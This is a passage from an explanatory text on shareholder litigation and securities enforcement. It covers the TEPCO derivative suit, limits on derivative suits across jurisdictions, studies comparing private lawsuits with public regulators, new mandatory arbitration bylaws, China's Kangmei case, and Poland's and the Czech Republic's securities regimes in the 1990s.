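The largest derivative suit in Japan, and probably anywhere, followed the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011. Its plaintiffs fit Nakahigashi and Puchniak's account well. Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* traces them to a group of anti-nuclear shareholders in Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) that formed after a 1989 reactor accident and spent years putting proposals to shareholder meetings. In November 2011, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, they asked the company's auditors to sue the directors. The auditors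 did not, and the shareholders filed suit in March 2012.

They eventually claimed ¥22 trillion. At the old rate the Nikko shareholders had faced, the filing fee would have been about ¥110 billion.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former directors to pay the company ¥13.321 trillion, plus 5% annual interest from June 2017 (Courts of Japan, 2022). The sum covered ¥1.615 trillion for decommissioning the plant, ¥7.083 trillion for compensating victims and ¥4.623 trillion for decontamination. A fifth director was not held liable because his failure to act dated from about July 2010, by which time it may have been too late to finish new defenses.

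On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the entire award. The central issue in both judgments was a 2002 government assessment that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. According to the appeal judgment, also published by Courts of Japan, engineers told one of the executives at a June 2008 meeting that the assessment implied a 15.7-meter wave at the plant, where the main buildings of four reactors stood at 10 meters. He asked for more study and did not decide on new defenses.

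The District Court had treated the assessment as a credible warning. The High Court noted that the body that issued it had later rated its confidence in the location and probability of such an earthquake as C on a scale from A to D. The High Court held that the tsunami was not foreseeable enough to oblige the directors to act, and ordered the plaintiffs to pay the costs of both trials. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) values the overturned award at about $90 billion.

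The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court, which had already upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (March 2026) gives the High Court's decision as the latest step in the case. Even if the award were reinstated, the company would recover little of it. The four former directors could not have paid anything close to ¥13 trillion, and one of them, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in October 2024. His heir accepted the inheritance on terms that limit liability to the value of the estate.

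Hamabe, who thinks the District Court was right, points out that the plaintiffs got as far as they did because the disaster was so public. Japanese plaintiffs have no general right to search the other side's files, but in this case investigations and criminal proceedings had made much of the evidence public. A controller's overpriced contract with his own firm does not produce public evidence of this kind.

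### Places that restrict suits

Japan made it cheap to sue and then added limits. Other places have settled on different combinations, and the stake a shareholder needs is only one part of each:

| Place | Stake needed to sue | Another important hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Any, held for six months | The court may demand a bond |
| Delaware | Any, held since the alleged wrong | Plaintiff must show that the board can't judge the claim impartially, or challenge its refusal to sue |
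| Texas | Up to 3%, if a listed company so chooses | Plaintiff must ask the board first |
| Britain | Any | The court must give permission |
| Germany | 1%, or shares with a face value of €100,000 | The court must give permission |
| Taiwan | 1%, held for six months | Plaintiff must ask the company first |

In Delaware, a shareholder can skip asking the board to sue if she shows that asking would be futile, for example because most of the directors took part in the deal. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 other states removed that exception, most of them by statute. Under these universal demand laws, a shareholder must always ask the board first. The board normally refuses, and a court will usually respect the refusal if the directors who made it were independent and investigated properly.

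The states changed their rules in different years, so economists could compare companies incorporated in those states with companies elsewhere, before and after each change. Ian Appel found that managers used the freedom to entrench themselves by having their companies adopt more provisions that make directors hard to remove. Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso found that the companies spent more on research and produced more patents, which suggests that the threat of a suit had made managers avoid risky projects. These findings could both be true, since managers with less to fear from shareholders can use the freedom well or badly.

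All such studies assume that the laws reduced the number of suits. Dain Donelson and colleagues counted the suits and found no detectable fall, so it is unclear what the differences between companies reflect. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, never adopted such a law, so even a sound result would come from an unusual set of companies.

Texas went further in May 2025, when it let listed companies set a minimum stake, up to 3%, for bringing derivative suits. Tesla, by then a Texas company, adopted the full 3% within days. Its shares were worth over a trillion dollars at the time, so a plaintiff would have needed more than $30 billion of them, whereas Richard Tornetta owned nine shares when he brought the Delaware suit over Elon Musk's pay.

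Supporters of the threshold argue that a holder of nine shares is a front for a lawyer, whereas an investor with 3% will weigh what a suit costs the company against what it might recover. At a company as large as Tesla, a 3% holder could gain from suing. If a suit brought in $1 billion, the holder's portion would be $30 million, more than most cases cost. But most outside shareholders of that size are index fund managers, and the $30 million would belong to their clients. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn about $15,000 a year in extra fees, and might lose the business of managing the company's pension plan.

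British law sets no minimum stake, but suits against the directors of listed companies are extremely rare. John Armour and colleagues searched British court filings from the mid-2000s and found almost none for breach of duty. The loser normally pays the winner's costs, and since 2007 a shareholder has needed the court's permission to continue a derivative claim. In 2023 the High Court refused permission to ClientEarth, an environmental group that held 27 shares in Shell and accused its directors of mismanaging climate risk. The judge doubted that a holder of so few shares was suing for the company's benefit. A Tokyo judge who took the same view might have ended the TEPCO case in its first year.

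These obstacles matter more now that Britain has dropped the minority vote on deals like James's, since suing afterwards is no easier than before.

### A plaintiff with a public purpose

Taiwan has tried to solve the problem by setting up a non-profit body, under a 2002 law, to sue as a shareholder. This body, the Securities and Futures Investors Protection Center, owns about a thousand shares in every listed company. Brokers and the stock exchange fund it. Since 2009 it has been able to bring derivative suits without holding the minimum stake, and to ask a court to remove a director who has seriously harmed the company. It can also represent investors in securities class actions.

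The center holds only a thousand shares, so it gains practically nothing from winning, but a common fund covers its costs and its staff are paid to bring cases. It has less reason than an American lawyer to settle early for a fee. It is also more likely than an activist group to have a reason to care about an ordinary overpriced contract. As a permanent plaintiff, it can build experience that a one-time litigant never gets.

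The center's weak point is its limited independence. Taiwan's financial regulator chooses its board, so it may be slow to pursue companies with political connections. The center has often sued after criminal prosecutions, which supply evidence it could hardly gather alone, so it may also miss self-dealing that prosecutors miss. Its limited budget forces it to choose among cases, and it has no owner or client to complain if it chooses badly. In 2014 China set up a similar body, which holds a hundred shares in each listed company and answers even more directly to the state.

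## Private lawsuits and public regulators in securities law

Taiwan's investor center uses the courts to do work that most countries leave mainly to a securities regulator. Securities law covers the sale and trading of shares, and mostly requires companies to tell investors the truth. When a company lies or leaves something out, investors can sue for their losses, or a regulator such as the SEC can investigate, fine those responsible and refer the worst cases to prosecutors. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether private lawsuits or public regulators do more for stock markets.

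### What each route can reach

Suppose Buyer's filings never mention that James owns 90% of Seller. Investors pay $50 for Buyer's shares, and the price falls to $40 when a newspaper reveals his stake. In the United States, people who bought before the news can claim the $10 a share in a class action, a single suit that a few investors bring on behalf of everyone in the same position. As in a derivative suit, a lawyer finances the case in return for part of the recovery, but the damages go to the investors rather than the company.

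The claim requires deception, however. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that giving minority shareholders an unfair price is not securities fraud if the company has disclosed the facts. If Buyer accurately reports James's stake and the price of the trucks, a shareholder who thinks the price is too high has to rely on company law. The court had also limited these suits to people who bought or sold shares, so a shareholder who held Buyer's shares throughout cannot bring one, even though she bears part of the loss from the overpayment.

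The SEC can bring and win a case without an injured buyer or proof that investors lost money. It can demand documents and testimony before anyone has proved a fraud. In 2023 it fined the ride-hailing company Lyft $10 million for failing to disclose a director's part in a large private sale of its shares. It can ask a court to bar an insider from serving as a director, and prosecutors can seek a prison term. The SEC can also watch trading across the whole market for signs of manipulation, which no single company's shareholders could afford to do.

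Public regulators gain little from winning a case, may know less about a company than its investors do, and in some countries take bribes or follow politicians' orders. Private lawyers have a reason to look for every profitable case, and politicians cannot order them to drop one.

In practice, private lawsuits and public enforcement depend on each other. In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) point out that American class actions usually rely on disclosure standards that the SEC writes and enforces. They also cite evidence that an SEC case makes private suits against the same company much more likely.

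### Shareholders paying shareholders

The company usually pays the damages in a class action, so its shareholders bear the cost. Suppose Buyer has 10 million shares, of which James owns 6 million, and investors overpaid by $10 a share for 1 million of the others. Buyer pays those investors $10 million, which reduces the value of every share by $1.

| Group | Receives | Bears through its shares | Net |
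|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who overpaid | $7.5 million | $1 million | +$6.5 million |
| Their lawyers, at 25% | $2.5 million | – | +$2.5 million |
| Minority shareholders who already held | – | $3 million | −$3 million |
| James | – | $6 million | −$6 million |

The long-standing minority shareholders pay $3 million of the $6 million although they did nothing wrong, while the people who sold at the inflated price keep their windfall. In a company with no controller, the $6 million would also fall on innocent shareholders. A fund that trades hundreds of stocks for decades will sell at inflated prices about as often as it buys at them, so the damages it collects are mostly its own money, less the fees of the lawyers on both sides. The managers who lied seldom pay anything, because the company or its insurer covers them.

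Jackson and Roe call this view of American securities suits conventional among legal scholars and cite John Coffee, who has called for suits against the insiders themselves. The objection is weaker where a controller such as James profited from the lie, since he bears 60% of the award. It is strongest for the widely held American companies that face most of these suits.

### Scoring the law in 49 countries

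La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, compared private lawsuits with public regulators. They asked a lawyer in each of the 49 countries with the largest stock markets what rules applied in December 2000 to a company selling shares to the public for the first time, and turned the answers into three scores from 0 to 1.

The disclosure score is the average of six items: whether every investor must receive a prospectus (the document describing the company and the shares), and whether the prospectus must reveal insiders' pay, large shareholders, insiders' shareholdings, unusual contracts, and deals with related parties.

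The liability score measures what an investor must prove to recover losses from a misleading prospectus:

| The investor must prove | Score |
|---|---|
| Only that the prospectus was misleading | 1 |
| Also that she relied on it, or that it caused her loss | 2/3 |
| Also that the defendant was negligent | 1/3 |
| Intent or gross negligence, or she cannot recover at all | 0 |

La Porta and colleagues scored the liability standard separately for the company and its directors, the bank that sold the shares, and the accountant, then averaged the three scores. A Dutch case shows why the standard matters. In the late 1980s the bank ABN Amro sold bonds backed by the German group Co-op AG. The prospectus left out 214 affiliated companies with debts of 1.5 billion marks, as accounting law allowed. When the bonds collapsed, the bank argued that even the accountants had missed the problem. The Dutch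 Supreme Court ruled that the bank had to investigate for itself and prove that it was not to blame. Investors won, but only after long litigation over a question that a clear statute would have settled in advance.

The public enforcement score averages five items: the regulator's independence and focus on securities, its power to write rules, its power to demand evidence, the orders it can issue, and the criminal penalties for a misleading prospectus.

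| | Disclosure | Liability | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Netherlands | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| France | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Japan | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Germany | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The researchers then estimated how stock markets differed between countries with different scores, controlling for income per head, the efficiency of the courts and the older index of shareholder rights. Each figure below is the difference associated with a two-standard-deviation increase in one score. For disclosure, that is roughly the increase from the Netherlands' score to that of the United States.

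| Outcome | Disclosure | Liability | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held by outside investors, % of GDP | +27 points | +23 points | +15 points |
| New companies' share offerings, per $1,000 of GDP | +$2.2 | +$1.9 | +$1.6 |
| Block premium | −13 points | −7 points | No reliable link |

In regressions that included all three scores, disclosure remained significant for all seven outcomes, liability for three and public enforcement for none. La Porta and colleagues concluded that securities laws work by making it easier for investors to protect themselves, and that poor countries should not expect a regulator to spur stock market growth. The public enforcement finding matched the null result for fines and prison terms in the self-dealing index.

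Some of their other results suggest more caution. Among the richer half of countries, stronger public enforcement was associated with larger markets, though only because of the regulator's power to write rules. Whether a country allowed class actions or contingency fees made no detectable difference, which counts against the claim that private suits drive the results. The scores also concern the sale of new shares, and only one of the six disclosure items is about related-party transactions, so the study provides limited evidence on a controller who cheats shareholders years after a share sale.

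### Counting regulators instead of powers

Jackson and Roe objected that a regulator's formal powers matter little if it has no staff to use them. They collected data on the staff and money each country devoted to overseeing securities markets, mainly from a 2006 directory of financial regulators, and divided staff by population and budgets by GDP. Their main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34.

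A country can rank very differently on its regulator's formal powers than on the regulator's resources. France scored 0.77 for formal powers, well above average, but its regulator's budget was about $29,000 per billion dollars of GDP, roughly a third of the mean. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulators per million people, and Spain had about 8.

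Formal scores also depend on debatable judgments. La Porta and colleagues gave a point to regulators that deal only with securities, which counted against Britain's combined financial regulator, although a broader view might help supervision. Japan scored zero partly because its system, as Jackson and Roe describe it, works through informal guidance. They also found a slightly negative correlation (−0.11) between the public enforcement score and the penalty score from the self-dealing index, although the two should measure something similar.

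The results changed when the analysis measured regulators' resources instead of their powers. Countries with better-staffed regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new share offerings, and the link was significant in 19 of 20 regressions. Disclosure remained important, but liability did not, and its estimated effect was often negative. A one-standard-deviation increase in the regulator's budget was associated with a near doubling of average stock market size, from about 80% of GDP. The same increase in the disclosure score was associated with a rise of less than a fifth.

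The doubling overstates what a typical country could expect. One standard deviation in regulators' budgets was about $109,000 per billion dollars of GDP, more than the average budget. The spread is that wide because of a few financial centers with small populations, such as Hong Kong and Luxembourg. Nigeria's reported budget was four times that of the United States relative to GDP, which Jackson and Roe suspected might be due to a misplaced decimal point. When they used methods that limit the influence of extreme cases, public enforcement was significant in 71% of regressions under one method and 50% under another. Disclosure was significant in 54% and 63%, respectively.

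They also measured public enforcement by government spending but private enforcement by the liability rules in the statutes. A fairer comparison would count the lawsuits investors brought or the money they recovered. Liability rules may have looked weak because they were measured only as written, which is also why regulators' formal powers had looked weak in 2006.

Jackson and Roe could not show whether larger regulatory budgets or market growth came first, and they expected causation to run both ways. But they noted that Congress cut the SEC's funding during the 1990s boom and raised it after Enron collapsed, so budgets don't simply rise with the market.

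Jackson and Roe did not stress what may be their most important result for self-dealing. Countries that spent more on regulators did not have lower block premiums or less concentrated ownership, whereas countries with stronger disclosure rules did. They suggest that regulators may be better at policing brokers and trading than at restraining controllers. Alternatively, countries with powerful controllers may need to spend more.

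Coffee has argued that the United States is unusual in enforcing securities law heavily through both private lawsuits and public regulators. Its regulators and prosecutors impose penalties that few other countries match, and its investors bring far more class actions. He suggests that this helps explain why investors often value foreign companies more highly once their shares trade in New York. It also makes the American example hard to use in the debate over private and public enforcement, because both sides can cite it.

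### Rules followed over time

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) avoided some of these problems by following the same countries over time and studying two European Union directives. The Market Abuse Directive of 2003 tightened the rules on insider trading and manipulation, and the Transparency Directive of 2004 tightened the rules on financial reports and the disclosure of large shareholdings. Both directives also strengthened supervision.

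Member states put the directives into force at different times, largely because some parliaments acted faster than others. The researchers could therefore compare countries that had just adopted a directive with countries that had not yet done so. This comparison removes the effect of events that moved all of Europe's markets at once.

Leuz (2011), in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, summarizes an early version of the study. Shares became easier to trade when the directives took effect, and companies' cost of capital fell, though the result for cost of capital was less robust. The gains came largely in countries that already had good regulation and well-staffed regulators, and strict enforcement also helped mostly in those countries. The weaker countries did not catch up, and in the final version the researchers conclude that harmonizing the rules made countries diverge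 further.

This supports Jackson and Roe's emphasis on resources, but it is less encouraging about reform, because whatever kept a country's regulator weak in the past will probably also weaken its enforcement of a new law. Leuz cautions that the study did not measure the costs of regulation. Easier trading also does not necessarily mean less tunneling, and the directives did not address whether conflicted deals were fair.

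A study of India by Dharmapala and Khanna, which Jackson and Roe cite, deals more directly with corporate governance. It compared companies subject to tougher governance rules, backed by serious public penalties, with similar companies not subject to them. Market value rose significantly more, relative to assets, at the companies under the tougher rules.

Research on the SEC has moved in the same direction. Kedia and Rajgopal found that companies near an SEC office were less likely to have to correct their accounts, which is consistent with managers fearing a nearby regulator. Jackson and Jeffery Zhang reviewed the later literature in 2024 and, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, consider it established that enforcement affects markets as well as being affected by them. Jackson is defending his own earlier conclusion, but most of the newer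 evidence comes from other researchers and better data. It shows that the 2006 study dismissed regulators too soon, as the contrast between Poland's active regulator and the Czech Republic's lack of one had already suggested, but not that private suits are useless.

### Arbitration clauses

American companies can now try to prevent class actions by their investors. For decades, the SEC's staff would not let a company go public on schedule if its charter or bylaws required investors to take securities claims to arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court case. On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced that such a clause would no longer affect whether a company could go public on schedule, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. Securities And Exchange Commission Adopts New Policy Statement* (2025). The commissioners voted 3 to 1 without seeking public comment, BCLP's *Divided SEC Clears Way for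 Mandatory Arbitration Clauses in Company Governance Documents* (2025) reports. The majority reasoned that a federal statute on arbitration generally requires courts to enforce these clauses, and that the SEC's job is to make sure companies disclose them.

Companies that have already sold shares can also adopt a mandatory arbitration clause. Many boards could do so without a shareholder vote, according to Paul Hastings' *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions in Governing Documents*.

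Few companies have tried it. Zion Oil & Gas, a small Texas explorer, amended its bylaws in late 2025. The first large company to try it was SpaceX, which raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion in June 2026, in the largest share offering in history, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*.

SpaceX's bylaws send most shareholder disputes, including derivative suits and claims of breach of duty, to the Texas Business Court. If that court makes a final ruling that it lacks jurisdiction over a claim, the claim goes to arbitration in Houston. Federal law reserves the main kind of securities fraud claim for federal courts, so those claims should end up in arbitration. Shareholders must bring their claims individually in either place, while SpaceX may combine them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws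 Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*.

The ban on class actions probably matters more than the choice of forum. In the Buyer example, a lawyer could earn $2.5 million from a class that had lost $10 million. An investor with 200 shares lost $2,000, and a quarter of that is $500, which would not cover an afternoon's work by the expert who must estimate how much the lie inflated the price. Large funds could still bring claims alone. Lawyers could also file thousands of small claims at once, and Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports warnings that SpaceX could face an impractical number of arbitrations. Lawyers also expect a court challenge. The ban on class actions in court is more vulnerable than the arbitration requirement, because the arbitration statute may not protect it.

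Most large companies cannot simply copy SpaceX, because they are incorporated in Delaware. An August 2025 amendment to Delaware law requires a company's charter or bylaws to leave shareholders at least one Delaware court in which to bring their claims. EIN Presswire's *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”* argues that this rules out compulsory arbitration of securities claims. Two lawyers at the law firm Freshfields disagree, partly because the amendment does not mention arbitration and federal law might override it. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026), expect the issue to change how states compete for companies.

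Delaware already allows arbitration of disputes about a company's internal affairs if shareholders sign a separate agreement. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to send a claim of self-dealing by a controlling shareholder to arbitration, but only because the suit predated the 2024 statute that permits such agreements. Nine days later he paused another case for arbitration, according to Mondaq's *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes*. These agreements suit companies with a few shareholders who can negotiate the terms, unlike people who buy SpaceX shares on the exchange.

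### Fewer cases from the SEC

The SEC's caseload has fallen, which weakens the argument that arbitration is acceptable because the agency can still punish fraud. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in the year to September 2024, and in the following year the number of new stand-alone cases fell by more than a quarter. New cases against public companies and their subsidiaries fell by about 30%, and the SEC filed nearly all of them before its chair, Gary Gensler, left in January 2025. In May 2025 his successor, Paul Atkins, told Congress that the agency had about 4,200 employees, about 15% fewer than at the start of its financial year.

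Jackson and Roe warned against reading too much into case counts, because a feared regulator may have few offenses to punish. That is unlikely to explain the drop in SEC cases, which coincided with a change of leadership and a loss of staff. Atkins has said that he wants to concentrate on fraud and on individuals, and has long objected that shareholders bear the fines companies pay. Critics make the same argument about class actions, and it is a reason to pursue James rather than Buyer. Whether the SEC now pursues individuals is a better test of the policy than the total number of cases.

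### China's representative actions

China made collective suits easier in its revised securities law, which took effect in March 2020. A state-backed investor center can now represent everyone harmed by a false disclosure once fifty investors authorize it. Investors are included unless they opt out, as in an American class action.

The first case concerned Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had reported tens of billions of yuan in cash that did not exist. The regulator also found that from 2016 to 2018 the company had passed about 11.6 billion yuan to its controlling shareholder and related parties without disclosing it. Under the old law, the regulator could fine the company at most 600,000 yuan. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou awarded 52,037 investors 2.46 billion yuan, about $385 million. It held the company, its controller Ma Xingtian, his wife and the auditor jointly liable for the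 full sum, and several independent directors liable for 5% or 10% of it. Another court sentenced Ma to twelve years in prison.

The judgment required the controller to pay damages personally, which rarely happens in American class actions, and the lawsuit recovered thousands of times more than the fine. But the investors relied on evidence the regulator had gathered, and a body that answers to the state chose to bring their case. That body has brought only a handful of cases since.

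## Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s

Studies of dozens of countries reveal little about how any one regulator behaves. *Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares Poland with its neighbor the Czech Republic. Both had to write their financial laws almost from scratch after communism fell in 1989. Poland passed a strict securities law and had an independent commission enforce it. The Czech Republic, which was part of Czechoslovakia until 1993, chose light rules and left enforcement to an office in its finance ministry.

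The title of "Coase Versus the Coasians" refers to the economist Ronald Coase. Many of his followers hold that investors need little regulation, because a company can promise in its charter to treat them well and an investor can sue if it breaks the promise. This works only if judges are able and willing to work through complicated contracts. Glaeser and colleagues doubted that underpaid and inexperienced judges would make the effort, and modeled when a regulator would do better.

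### Why a judge may let James go

Suppose an official has to decide whether James illegally hid his stake in Seller. The official can investigate and learn the truth, at a cost *c* in time and effort, or decide without investigating. He values being right, whether that means punishing the guilty or freeing the innocent, and this satisfaction is worth *b* to him. He may also gain *a* from every punishment, deserved or not, because it helps his career or his agency's budget. A fraction *p* of suspects are guilty. His average payoff per suspect is:

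- (1 − *p*)*b* if he lets everyone go
- *a* + *pb* if he punishes everyone
- *b* + *pa* − *c* if he investigates

For a fully independent judge, *a* is zero. A regulator whose career depends on finding violations has a higher *a*. Suppose that 30% of suspects are guilty, being right is worth 10 and an investigation costs 3.5:

| Reward for each punishment | Let everyone go | Punish everyone | Investigate |
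|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 8.3 |

The neutral judge lets James go because most suspects are innocent and finding the guilty ones is not worth the effort. A moderate reward leads the official to investigate, while a large one leads him to punish everybody, as an overzealous regulator does in the model.

The cost of investigating matters as much as the reward. If good disclosure lowers the cost to 2, even the judge investigates, because his payoff from doing so is now 8. If the cost is above 4.2, no reward will make the official investigate, and a larger reward only moves him from letting everyone go to punishing everyone. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that a country with a very inefficient legal system may do better to tolerate leniency.

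Indiscriminate punishment also fails to deter, because James has no reason to obey the law if the official will punish him whatever he does. In an extension of the model, fewer people break the rules when officials investigate, but for some parameter values the same country can settle into either careful investigation or blanket punishment. When one official punishes indiscriminately, more people break the rules, and the other officials then have less reason to check who is guilty.

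In principle the best solution is a professional judge with a high *b*, but training judges and building their prestige may take decades. The researchers would still leave criminal cases to judges, because wrongly imprisoning someone does so much harm. Their model assumes a continental judge, who has to investigate the facts himself, and leaves out the American plaintiff's lawyer, who investigates in return for part of the recovery. In *Efficient Regulation*, Shleifer (2010) later applied the argument well beyond finance, attributing the spread of regulation mainly to courts that cannot settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially.

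### Similar courts, different rules

Poland and the Czech Republic were both industrialized, had spent four decades under Soviet-style planning, and reformed quickly. In a 1996 survey of confidence in the fair administration of justice, the Czech Republic scored 2.93 out of 6 and Poland 2.92, compared with 5.78 for New Zealand and 1.77 for Russia. Their company laws were also fairly similar. Poland scored 3 and the Czech Republic 2 on the older anti-director index, a gap well within that index's known errors. But the Czechs were much richer, with an income per head of $5,727 in 1989, compared with $3,045 in Poland.

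Securities law was where they parted. Václav Klaus, the Czech finance minister and later prime minister, said that reform meant applying "the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago". The original laws differed on most points that matter to an outside shareholder:

| | Poland, 1991 | Czech Republic, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent commission | Office in the finance ministry |
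| Prospectus and permission before public trading | Yes | No |
| Financial reports | Monthly, quarterly, half-yearly, annual | Annual |
| Disclosure of large stakes | From 10% | None |
| Offer to the other shareholders | On passing 50% | None |
| Trading off the exchange | Prohibited | Allowed |
| "Honest trading" duty for brokers | Yes | No |

Poland relied on intermediaries, such as brokers and the banks that hold securities for mutual funds, for much of the enforcement of its securities laws. The American SEC had done the same in the 1930s, because a regulator can watch a few dozen brokers more easily than every company and trader. The Polish securities commission could take away a broker's license without going to court. A broker who objected had to appeal, so it was the broker who had to wait for the courts.

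In 1994 the Polish state sold shares in Bank Śląski, which owned the country's largest broker. When evidence emerged that the broker had favored insiders in allocating the shares, the securities commission revoked the broker's license over the finance ministry's opposition. In another case, the conglomerate Elektrim failed to disclose in a prospectus that it had agreed to sell shares in a valuable subsidiary below the market price. The commission referred the case to a prosecutor, and outside shareholders used their rights under company law to push for a new board. Elektrim's top manager had to step down.

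These cases fit the model's description of a motivated regulator, but they don't show whether the commission also punished innocent people. Glaeser and colleagues give no figures on this, although it is the danger they identify in their model.

### How Czech funds emptied companies

The Czech government gave away most of its large companies. Citizens bought cheap voucher booklets and either bid for shares with the vouchers or handed them to an investment fund. Banks had founded many of the largest funds. Some 8 million of the country's 10.4 million people took part, and by 1996 about 15 funds owned two-thirds of the shares on the Prague exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996).

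Fund managers often owned little of the fund they ran, so they gained from almost any transfer of its assets to themselves. Suppose a fund owns 300,000 shares in a machine maker, trading at 1,000 crowns each. It sells them privately for 600 crowns each to an offshore company owned by the managers of both the fund and the machine maker. The fund's investors lose 120 million crowns. The machine maker then sells its output to the same offshore company at a low price, and its other shareholders lose as well.

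Polish law would have required the sale to take place on the exchange, the buyer to reveal its stake, and the banks holding the funds' assets to refuse unlawful instructions. Czech law required none of this. Glaeser and colleagues trace the term "tunneling" to the Czech experience.

Viktor Kožený was the best-known Czech fund manager. His Harvard funds, which had no connection with Harvard University, promised people ten times what they had paid for their vouchers. He later turned the funds into a holding company, which the rules for funds did not cover, and moved abroad. In 2010 a Prague court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for fraud. In 1997, more than a billion crowns disappeared within days from another group of funds, CS Fondy.

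Private trades made such transfers easy to hide. Fungáčová (2007), in *Can the Market Fix a Wrong Administrative Decision?*, cites a finding that direct and block trades, made outside the exchange's central market, accounted for 88.5% of Prague's trading in 1996 and 91.1% in 1997. A single share could have several prices on the same day.

### What the two markets produced

| | Poland | Czech Republic |
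|---|---|---|
| Listed share issues, end of 1994 | 44 | 1,024 |
| Listed share issues, end of 1996 | 83 | 1,628 |
| Listed share issues, end of 1998 | 218 | 283 |
| Market value, 1994 | $3.1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Market value, 1998 | $20.5 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Market value, 1998, % of GDP | 14.1 | 24.2 |
| First share sales for cash by private companies, 1991 to 1998 | 136 | 0 |
| Money raised in public share offerings, 1996 to 1998 | $2.5 billion | 0 |

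Glaeser and colleagues regard the difference in share offerings, 136 in Poland and none in the Czech Republic, as perhaps their strongest evidence, since raising money is arguably a stock market's main function. The Czech count excludes shares that companies offered to their existing shareholders, for which there were no data, and the $134 million that one foreign-controlled company raised in London in 1998.

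The Czech market remained larger relative to the economy, but its measured size was inflated. The World Bank estimated it at about 14% of GDP in 1997 instead of 30%, according to the IMF's *Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes* (1999). The estimate excluded shares the government held and avoided counting the same assets twice, once in a company's shares and again in the shares of a fund that owned them. The Polish figure in the table has no such correction, so the two are hard to compare.

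Dyck and Zingales found that the price of corporate control was far higher in the Czech Republic than in Poland, which is consistent with the evidence from share sales. However, their sample included only a handful of control sales from each country.

### What else could explain the gap

The voucher scheme is the most serious rival explanation, and it also accounts for most of the delistings. A company that applied to the Prague exchange in the ordinary way had to be at least two years old and offer the public at least a fifth of an issue worth 100 million crowns or more. Privatized companies were exempt, and the state listed them automatically. Some managers were surprised to learn that their companies' shares were on the exchange.

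In 1997 the Prague exchange expelled 75% of its companies, while the New York exchange lost 6%. Fungáčová found that which companies left depended mostly on factors already known before or during privatization. Poland had started with nine companies and added others as they qualified, so its list was almost certain to grow. The delistings are therefore poor evidence about regulators. They did hurt small shareholders, who could no longer sell their shares on the exchange and had no rules giving them another way out.

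Glaeser and colleagues reply that a regulator did not need to watch 1,600 companies when so few funds held most of the shares. This is a good answer for tunneling, which relatively few funds and their associates carried out, but it does less to explain why new companies stayed away from the Czech stock market. Poland had nearly four times as many people, and its economy was growing faster. Polish industrial production rose by 73% between 1991 and 1998, while Czech production fell by 3%. Growing companies need money, so some of the 136 Polish companies might have sold shares under weaker rules too.

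Stringham, Boettke and Clark (2008) argue in *Are regulations the answer for emerging stock markets?* that government intervention hindered the Czech market from the beginning, that the case for Poland's superiority is overstated, and that Czech regulators lacked the skill and the incentives to help. They are right that the Czech market was a poor example of laissez-faire, since the state put companies on it by decree. But funds and brokers were lightly regulated, and private substitutes for regulation didn't appear. The funds formed associations, but some of the powerful members were tunneling. Although some Czech companies listed in Vienna and Berlin, none raised capital there. A company could have copied Polish rules into its charter, but Czech judges would have had to interpret them.

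Hungary's rules were stricter than the Czech Republic's but less strict than Poland's. Its companies raised about $80 million in 1997 and 1998, more than Czech companies and far less than Polish ones. Yet its stock market was the largest of the three relative to GDP, at 29.2%, though a single foreign-controlled telephone company made up half of it. Hungary therefore fits the argument of Glaeser and colleagues on money raised but not on market size.

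The comparison avoids one weakness of the cross-country studies. Both governments chose their approach before they had much of a stock market, so a thriving market cannot have produced the Polish law. Glaeser and colleagues also found no sign that Czech financial institutions lobbied over their country's law.

Still, Poland and the Czech Republic differed in income, size, growth, privatization and half a dozen legal rules, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Poland had both a more motivated regulator and easier access to information, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward *a* from that of the cost *c*. The commission's motivation is also inferred from its independence and conduct, without data on pay or careers. Poland is good evidence for the more modest claim that a country with weak courts can have a stock market where new companies raise money from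 strangers. Russia, with even weaker courts, relied more on shareholder votes and private rights.

### The Czech commission of 1998

The Czech government began to tighten its rules in 1996, but the market did not recover, which suggests that missing regulation was not the only problem. Tomáš Ježek, who designed the voucher scheme and then chaired the Prague exchange, accepted that new laws would not be enough, and Euromoney's *International equity* reports his view that enforcement was now the difficulty. In April 1998 the country established an independent securities commission.

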